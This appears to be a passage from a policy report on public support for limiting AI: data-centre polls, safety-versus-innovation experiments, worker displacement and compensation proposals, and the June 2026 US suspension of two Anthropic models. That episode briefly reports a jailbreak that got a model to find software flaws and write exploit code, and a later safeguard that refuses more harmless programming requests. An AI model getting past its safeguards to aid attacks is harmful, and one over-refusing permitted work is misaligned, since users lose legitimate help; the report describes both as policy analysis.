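| The Economist/YouGov | Not reported | 60 | 24 | 16 |

The first two polls took place at about the same time, yet they differ by 22 points on opposition. Leaving out everyone who took neither side removes nearly all of that gap:

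Annenberg: 49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70 per cent opposed

Gallup: 71 ÷ (71 + 27) = 72 per cent opposed

So the two polls probably found much the same opinions, and the people who chose "neither" would have split in the same proportions as everyone else if Annenberg had made them choose a side. A politician who sees only Gallup's figure might not realise that nearly a third of the public has no firm view.

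The neutral option less easily explains the difference in strong opposition, which was 48 per cent in Gallup's poll and 31 per cent in Annenberg's, because someone who strongly opposes a data centre has little reason to choose "neither". Only Gallup's question mentioned AI, but Change Research (2026) tested both versions on randomly chosen voters and found that naming AI made little difference.

Support for data centres depended more on how close they would be than on how their electricity use was described. In April 2026 Change Research found that 35 to 37 per cent of voters supported building data centres nationally, but only about 25 per cent did locally. In a Caltech experiment, describing a data centre's electricity use in different ways had little effect, even though one version compared it to that of 100,000 homes and an aluminium smelter.

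Opposition has also risen for reasons other than question wording. Pollsters for Heatmap, a news site, asked voters the same question four times in a year, and the share opposed to a data centre near them rose from 42 to 75 per cent, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed in both of its surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 percentage points in about four months (95 per cent confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), an increase that a change in who answered cannot explain.

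While opposition to data centres grew, Annenberg found no clear change in the share of people who thought AI would harm the country, or in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of water, energy and other resources, 22 per cent mentioned quality of life and about a fifth mentioned costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*.

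Much of this opposition could therefore disappear if data centres caused fewer problems for the people living near them. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for more oversight of AI. Asked to choose between banning a local data centre and building it with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Only 38 per cent did so when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards on safety, security, transparency and workers' interests.

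Opposition to data centres is fragile support for a government that wants to slow AI. Opponents may be content once a data centre moves to another county or its owner pays for a dedicated power station, but neither change reduces the computing power available to developers.

### Safety against innovation

The best evidence on what people want from AI regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

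People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules.

The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not depend on it, and each proposal won half the time on average. If p is the share of the other pairs in which people chose safety over innovation, then:

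0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p

This gives a p of about 0.6, meaning that people chose safety over innovation in roughly three out of five direct comparisons.

The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and weak enough in China that chance could explain it. People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable cared more about safety. Safety mattered less to wealthier, better-educated people in professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most officials and AI developers.

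Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was high in all seven countries and had no clear link with trust in government. This seems to differ from the pandemic, when people who trusted the government were slightly more likely to comply with restrictions, and from climate policy, where trust was associated with support.

This is probably because the question involved no sacrifice. A person who distrusts politicians can still want someone to control technology companies, and can agree that AI needs rules without relying on a minister's promise. Her trust in the government would probably matter more if it asked her to give up an AI tool because of a danger that only experts could assess. The result is encouraging for governments with little public trust, but only for rules that burden someone other than the people asked to support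 them.

Two American polls had results in the same direction as the experiment's. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup survey by Vigers and Lall, found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. However, 79 per cent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 per cent must have held both views, and respondents did not have to choose between them.

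In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. They also preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 per cent to 21. But 63 per cent chose a temporary ban when the only alternative was no rules.

A ban on more powerful systems is close to the cap that Barnett describes, so support for such a cap could be anywhere from 21 to 63 per cent, depending on the alternative. The institute has an interest in showing support for oversight, and it told respondents that standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. An opponent of regulation would have described the same standards differently.

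### Questions that include a cost

The main weakness of these polls is that they rarely ask people to give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose safety without paying more for anything. On average, they rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the midpoint of the scale, as people might if every option seemed free. Gallup did mention slower development, but that is a loss to the country, and someone who has never used AI may not see it as a loss to herself.

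The Australian polls on Vietnam showed that people can support an aim and still reject the sacrifice it requires. But losing a son is much more serious than going without a better chatbot, so those polls don't show how far support for a limit on compute would fall.

One survey did include a personal cost, but it was the cost of building data centres rather than limiting them. A POLITICO poll of more than 2,000 people, described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, found that many Americans would support a data centre in their area even if it raised their electricity bills a little. If people will pay to have data centres, they may also object to losing them. But the poll appeared before the 2026 midterm elections, while local opposition was rising quickly, so its result may already be out of date.

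Many people may see limits on data centres as a way to save money. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38 per cent expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs over the next ten years, and only 14 per cent expected a good one. Support for New York's pause is therefore weak evidence that people would accept a limit that made them worse off.

A conjoint experiment could test this directly by asking people to choose between two caps on training that differ in how much they raise the price of an AI subscription, how long they delay medical advances, how many companies get exemptions and whether China agrees to the same cap. These choices would still be hypothetical, so for a stricter test researchers could offer people real money to give up their AI tools for a month and see how much they ask for.

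### Growing dependence on AI

Barnett argues that limits on AI will become harder to impose as people come to depend on it. Once businesses, armies and households build AI into their routines, they will notice more what they would lose from limits, even if the danger has grown too. Investors will also have spent heavily on data centres, expecting AI to keep improving. He expects AI companies to lobby against limits, and thinks dependence is hard to reverse.

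If he is right about the public, frequent users of AI should already be less willing to restrict it. Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026 gives a rough test.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to be good for the US (%) | Say government has done too little to regulate AI (%) | Oppose a local data centre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 71 | 64 |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 14 | 70 | 60 |
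| Many times, or almost every day | 29 | 63 | 60 |

Frequent users were much more optimistic about AI, but most of them still wanted more regulation. The eight-point gap between them and non-users in support for more regulation could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against Barnett's argument, because people can use something often without depending on it. A student who asks a chatbot for recipes can go back to a cookbook, but a hospital that has replaced its booking staff with AI cannot quickly go back to its old system. The survey questions were also about regulation in general, and frequent users gave up nothing by answering them.

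How much a restriction burdens people also depends on what the government restricts. A cap on training lets people keep the tools they have and denies them only future ones, which they may miss less. Partly for this reason, Barnett recommends leaving existing models available. But if a company had already trained a dangerous model, officials would have to control how people use AI, and people's dependence on it would matter far more. A long pause on data centres could also affect current users if demand kept growing while the number of chips did not.

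Technical progress could make the limits more burdensome even if people do not become more dependent. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 27 units of computing power today would need only 1 in three years, so the government would have to cut its cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level by then to keep the same ability out of reach.

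Unless governments also slowed research into efficiency, a cap that at first restricted a handful of companies could extend to universities, small firms and eventually people with powerful home computers. Governments would then be asking more and more people to comply, and would face many of the enforcement problems that a limit on a few companies avoids.

On the other hand, people may overestimate how hard it would be to do without AI. Brazilians had depended on electricity for generations, yet they kept up much of their reduction in use long after the 2001 quotas ended. But they could choose which appliances to turn off, and they kept most of their supply. A business that relied on one AI model for all its accounts might have no such choice.

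Barnett also acknowledges that job losses or harmful uses of AI could turn people against it. The polls on data centres show that opinion can quickly turn that way even while AI use is common. At least for now, dependence on AI therefore seems more likely to make companies and governments resist limits than to make the public resist them.

That still supports some of the early steps Barnett recommends, such as tracking where AI chips are and developing ways to monitor them. These steps would barely affect most people today, and without them a government might later be unable to enforce a cap that the public was willing to accept.

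### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

The most obvious objection to limiting compute is that people would lose the good AI could do. Medicine is probably the most persuasive example. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research. Of the 13 areas covered in Annenberg's two surveys, medical research was the only one in which more people expected benefit than harm.

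These losses would be hard to see. If a cap on training delayed a cancer drug by two years, patients who died in the meantime would not know that the drug could have existed. A café owner under lockdown knew what she was losing, so she had reason to demand that the government justify the lockdown. A government could keep an unwise cap on AI for years without facing the same pressure.

The cap's benefits would be as hard to see as those of any successful prevention, so public support would be a poor guide to whether the cap was worth having. Support could also change suddenly, for example if another country used a larger model to develop the drug and began treating its own patients.

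The other main objection is that a country which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett accepts this and concludes that lasting limits need international agreement and inspections. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear weapons sites despite deep distrust. AI inspectors would also need access to military data centres, which governments might refuse.

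Levi's theory is a reason to think such an agreement would affect public acceptance as well as security. If people consent to a sacrifice when others do their share, Americans may resist a cap that Chinese companies can ignore. The theory concerns fellow citizens, though, and nobody has shown that it works the same way between countries. During the 1970s oil shortages, many Americans worried more that their own oil companies were cheating them than that foreigners were taking more than their share.

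Limits on chip exports avoid this objection because they hold back the rival. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported export controls on AI hardware and software. Most of the cost of these controls falls on foreign buyers and a few American companies, so the poll is weak evidence that Americans would accept limits on themselves.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that an international cap would have to overcome some public indifference in the two leading AI countries. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about a deal in which both countries accept the same limits and inspect each other's data centres. Such a deal might appeal to people who would reject a limit on their own country alone.

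## Support for workers displaced by AI

A government that lets AI development continue may still have to respond when AI takes over people's work. It could ask the public to accept the job losses for the sake of cheaper services and faster progress, or to accept taxes, limits on automation or shorter working hours that would slow the losses or reduce the harm they cause.

Different responses to AI displacement burden different people. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours, and AI reduces the work to 3,200 hours. If the insurer dismisses 20 clerks, they bear nearly all of the loss. If the law cuts the working week to 32 hours, all 100 can keep their jobs, but at the same hourly wage each loses a fifth of their pay. A tax that discourages the insurer from using AI makes insurance more expensive, and taxpayers have to fund any income support for the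 20 clerks.

A government that tolerates job losses doesn't need dismissed clerks to comply with any rule, but they can vote against it. Customers and taxpayers can also vote against a government that makes them pay to prevent the losses.

### The labour market in late 2026

In the United States, AI seems so far to have reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that promotes training. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent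 below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the wider economy. Higher interest rates and unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed to the fall in hiring. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that between 6 and 16 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs. They think the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven of these workers could move to new jobs with little or no retraining.

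### Why missing hires are hard to compensate

Suppose 1,000 graduates apply each year to a company that used to hire 100 of them and now hires 60. Forty people miss out on a job they would otherwise have had, but nobody can tell which 40. If the job pays $20,000 a year more than their next best option, they lose $800,000 between them. A government could divide that sum among all 1,000 applicants, but each would get only $800. The 60 who got the job and the 900 who would have missed out anyway would receive as much as the 40 who lost $20,000.

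A coal miner can prove his loss with a redundancy notice, but a graduate who hears nothing after an interview has no proof that AI was the reason, and may not suspect it. She has no former colleagues to organise with, and if she has never worked, she may not qualify for unemployment benefit. A deal that protects existing staff could even make her position worse, because an employer that has promised not to dismiss anyone can stop hiring instead.

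Governments can avoid the problem by paying everyone, subsidising employers who hire beginners, or creating public jobs. But these measures also help many people who have lost nothing, so they cost more for each person who has lost something.

### What people want when they worry about automation

Workers worried about new technology may want something other than the compensation economists often recommend for people who lose from it. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in Spain and distinguished between policies that compensate the losers and policies that prevent or slow the change. On average, people thought new technology at work was a good thing. Those who worried about it wanted it slowed down, and an experiment supported this finding. But there was little evidence that worried workers, or those whose jobs were easiest to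 automate, wanted more compensation than others did. Few people overall favoured slowing technology, so the survey is evidence of a worried minority rather than general alarm.

Workers may doubt that compensation would arrive, or they may value the job for more than its wage, as many dockers and miners did. Either would explain why worry led them to demand protection instead of money.

Telling people about automation does not reliably change which policies they support. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, describes three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), evidence that automation threatened more jobs corrected people's beliefs about the threat, but they still opposed trade and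 immigration.

An average effect of zero can also result from opposite changes that cancel out, as in the German survey on enforced masks and travel limits. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found such opposing effects in the United States and Germany when they gave randomly chosen people scientific evidence on how automation was likely to affect jobs. The evidence reduced concern, but its effect on the policies people wanted depended on what they already believed about the future of work.

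Another experiment contradicts the finding that fear does not increase demand for compensation. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023), a summary by the researchers, reports that fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. The workers also said they planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. The studies covered different countries and asked different questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

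All of these studies began before generative AI was in wide use. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an online experiment that randomly exposed some of its 1,041 participants, all working-age adults in the UK, to generative AI. Those exposed felt no more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but also more supportive of progressive social policy. Self-interest can't easily explain this, and participants may have been thinking of other people who could lose their jobs. In Britain, workers who expect to gain from AI support redistribution about as much as those who expect to lose.

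The experiment took place in mid-2023, and the researchers think self-interest may matter more once people can see who is winning and losing, according to the University of St.Gallen. A clerk whose department has stopped hiring may respond differently from one trying a chatbot for the first time.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites newer studies by Heinrich and Witko (2025) and Chueri (2026) that also found support for slowing or regulating technology. But as with limits on data centres, support in principle does not show how much people would give up for such measures.

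### What political parties offer

Chueri and Törnberg also examined whether politicians offer what worried workers want. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find 5,317 about AI and work and to record which responses each speaker proposed. A researcher also classified 538 speeches by whether they concerned AI and work, and the model's labels matched the researcher's 97.8 per cent of the time.

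| Proposed response | Share of mentions (%) | Most common theme |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting AI and investing in it | 55.2 | Growth and national investment |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8 | Copyright and creative work |
| Training | 20.6 | New skills for employees |
| Compensation | 2.3 | Income support |

The 2.3 per cent represents only 125 mentions in more than three years, and about 45 of those were about shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg counted taxes meant to discourage automation as regulation, so the figure leaves out some proposals to make companies pay. But only about a quarter of the proposals to regulate AI were mainly about protecting jobs.

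Most parties on the right, including radical-right parties, presented AI as an opportunity, even though research has linked the risk of automation to support for the radical right. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, and those parties most often proposed regulation in response. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often but proposed promoting AI more than restricting it.

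A worker who wants automation slowed therefore has few parties to choose from outside the radical left and some of the greens. Most people in the Spanish survey did not want to slow technology either, so this does not prove that parties are ignoring the public. Parliaments may also talk more about compensation once job losses become obvious, but by then employers may no longer need the cooperation of the people they are replacing.

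### A public stake in AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund to share the gains from AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a one-time tax that would take 50 per cent of the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in the fund, which would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would use the shares' voting rights to influence the companies. According to Fortune (2026), the plan would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million.

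Sanders expects the fund to earn a dividend of 5 per cent a year:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

That is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the fund would also support programmes such as health care, education and housing.

The dividend looks optimistic. If the companies paid the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay the same amount to the owners of the other half of the shares. The total of $700 billion is more than the companies in the S&P 500 together paid in dividends in 2024. The fund could sell shares instead, but if it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, it would have less than half left after 14 years.

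A payment of $1,000 would also do little for a clerk who has lost a $60,000 salary. If the government instead divided the $350 billion among 11 million workers, the middle of McKinsey's range, each would get about $32,000 a year. Unlike a payment to everyone, this would require officials to decide who had lost work because of AI, and people who were never hired would struggle to qualify.

The plan has an advantage over an ordinary promise of future spending, because if AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, the value of the public's shares should rise along with the need for support. This would fail if AI replaced many workers but competition kept the companies' profits low, or if the profits went to other firms. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that if AI could do all essential work, most income would eventually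 go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. The paper recommends giving everyone a share of such capital, or a basic income funded by taxing it. A fund that held only the companies developing AI models might miss much of that income.

Critics object to the control the plan would give the government. In the opinion article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* points to the commission's power. That power is part of the plan's purpose, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But blocking a profitable product could reduce everyone's payment, and people who had come to rely on the money might then oppose the limits on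 AI that Sanders wants to make possible.

Sanders compares the plan to the funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, replies that AI companies are very different from the industries behind most such funds. Norway's oil fields cannot move, whereas engineers can leave an AI company and investors can back a rival abroad. Investors would also have to trust a promise that the government would take half of the stock only once. This is a version of the miners' problem, since a later government could break the promise after they had invested.

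### Cash or jobs

Even if displaced workers receive money, it may not be enough. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), cites an American poll in which 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. It suggests that whether people choose to stop working matters a great deal. Losing a job harms mental health more than the lost income can explain, while people who retire voluntarily are usually content. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, although neither their income nor their routine has changed. Social expectations seem to cause part of the harm, so the harm might lessen if not working became normal. It would probably be worse if AI replaced some people while most of their neighbours still had jobs.

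Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Someone who had never been hired could apply without proving that AI was the reason. But a former analyst may not want to become a carer, even at the same pay. Chan and colleagues note that secure, well-paid government jobs in the Gulf states can support high wellbeing but leave people dependent on the state.

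### The case for taxing automation

Neither cash nor public jobs would give employers much reason to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that employers may automate more than is good even for their own profits. Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces them reduces spending on other companies' products as well as its own.

Suppose ten identical companies pay $100 for each task that a person does, and AI could do it for $30. People spend half of their wages on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 per cent of their lost pay. The spending that the industry loses for each automated task is:

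0.5 (share spent in the industry) × 0.7 (share of pay not replaced) × $100 = $35

A company that automates the task saves $70 but bears only a tenth of the lost spending, or $3.50, so it gains $66.50. The other nine companies lose $31.50 between them, which reduces the industry's gain to $35. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and a company will pay up to $66.50 to overcome the difficulty even though the industry gains only $35. In the model, the ten companies therefore automate almost twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. They can't solve this with a voluntary agreement, since each would profit by breaking it.

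A tax of $31.50 on each automated task would make every company take the full loss of spending into account. Neither a basic income paid to everyone nor a tax on profits would change a company's choice between a worker and AI. The government could use revenue from the automation tax for retraining, which would reduce the lost spending if it helped people find work.

The argument for the tax depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. If they soon replace all their lost pay, no spending is lost and the case for the tax disappears. A government would also have to estimate the right rate, and a country that taxed automation when others did not could lose business to foreign rivals. Customers would see higher prices but not the jobs the tax had saved, so even a well-designed tax might be unpopular for the same reason as France's fuel tax.

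### Who would bargain for office workers

The successful agreements in mining and on the docks relied on unions that employers or governments could not ignore. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Claims clerks may work from home in a dozen states, and striking gives them little leverage over an insurer once software can do their work.

Office workers have more leverage while their employers still need them to explain the work and check the AI's output. Film and television writers used their leverage early. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, they won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. They work for many employers on short contracts, but one union represents them across the industry.

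If fear of automation leads people to join unions, workers in other occupations might follow. But the evidence is mixed. In the United States, Germany and Italy, political messages about AI and jobs changed the policies people wanted but made them less likely to take political action.

In Sweden, employers and white-collar unions have jointly run an organisation called TRR since 1974 to help office workers who lose their jobs find new ones. Employers pay into it continually, so workers don't have to wait for a future government to fund it. But about two-thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, and TRR helps people who have been made redundant, not graduates looking for a first job.

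American workers may get a national forum on AI before they get a union. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, a newsletter, describes a commission on AI and work led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House. Its members come from business, labour, universities and government, and it will make recommendations after about a year. Germany's coal commission had a similarly broad membership, but it could not stop the government from departing from its plan. Raimondo also leads RAISE US, which is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). RAISE US can offer workers training, but it is poorly placed to bargain against its own backers.

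A promise to support displaced workers would be more credible if companies started paying before most of the jobs disappeared, and if the law fixed in advance how support would grow as employment fell. AI companies also still need permits for new data centres, so a state could refuse permits to any company that stopped paying into a fund for workers. However, the state might prefer to spend the money on the towns where the data centres stand.

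Paying everyone gives many voters, including graduates who have no union, a reason to defend the payments, but it doesn't guarantee that the payments will be protected. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Although the dividend is very popular, the governor cut it by about half in 2016, when the state was short of money.

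## Emergency powers over AI models

A government that thinks an AI model is dangerous may want to stop people using it the same day, whereas deciding how to support displaced workers can take years. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Congress had passed no law for such a case, so officials used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreign buyers.

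### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source close to the company, reports that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

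On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

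The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access.

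Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

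### Reasons and notice

Lutnick did not say in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.

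If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have used another model, so the suspension removed little danger. But officials may have been more worried about the next jailbreak. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that people would soon unlock Fable 5's more dangerous abilities. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether that fear was reasonable.

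The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

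Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the restrictions and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic could hardly plan to meet the conditions for lifting the order without knowing what they were.

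By Tyler's standards, this was a poor procedure. Officials talked to Anthropic before acting, but they applied no published rule and gave little explanation. Anthropic still obeyed within five hours, while publicly objecting to how the government had used its power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear".

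### The route of appeal

Export control law gives companies few ways to challenge such an order. The statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections companies normally use to sue a federal agency. A company can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds good grounds for that argument. A foreign user who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model itself. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and using Fable 5 looks similar. The department could reply that a foreign company might ask a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, yet it restricted foreign nationals from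 all countries. Rozenshtein was less sceptical and thought the legal basis plausible, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology.

Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic. A company that loses its main product for even a few weeks may prefer a quick deal to a long case, so the lack of a court ruling is weak evidence of whether an order was lawful.

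### The cost to users and public opinion

Most people lost very little, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their software risked interruptions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of the models also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers took the episode as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

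Programmers were still affected after the suspension ended, because Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Nobody could tell whether the safeguard had prevented an attack, although users could see the refusals.

No good poll seems to have measured public approval of the suspension. The closest is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

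| Question | Government (%) | AI company (%) | No opinion or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do you trust more to decide whether the model is safe? | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | 49 | 15 | 35 |

Among respondents who took a side, 68 per cent trusted the government more to judge the model, and 77 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in general. But more than half of all respondents did not know enough about the dispute to say whom they trusted more. Only 9 per cent of those who had heard of any AI tool had used Claude in the past month, so not many people had a personal reason to follow the news.

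In the same survey, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". The question did not specify who would decide this or how large the risk would have to be, which were the main points in dispute in June. The published results also show no "unsure" option for this question, which probably raised the figure.

An earlier poll seems at first to contradict this result. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults in February 2026 for ITIF, a technology think tank, which reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Forty-five per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government, 35 per cent supported it and 20 per cent were unsure.

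That poll concerned a dispute over military use, so the 45 per cent does not measure opposition to safety shutdowns. According to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*, Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits. The government would have used emergency laws to make a company loosen its limits on AI. A person who fears AI could oppose that and support an emergency shutdown for the same reason. In the same poll, 67 per cent said companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently.

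The poll is more useful as a warning that support may depend on party loyalty. Under a Republican administration, Republicans supported using emergency laws by 54 per cent to 29, while Democrats opposed it by 57 to 28. If people judge an emergency power by who holds it, support could reverse after an election, even if the law and the danger stay the same.

### Four proposals for a new law

Several politicians, and Anthropic itself, have proposed replacing improvised orders with a defined power. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

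In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down. Politico then published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft.

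In November, California published recommendations that include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, independent safety testing, and a power to limit how far AI systems improve themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a broader law that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

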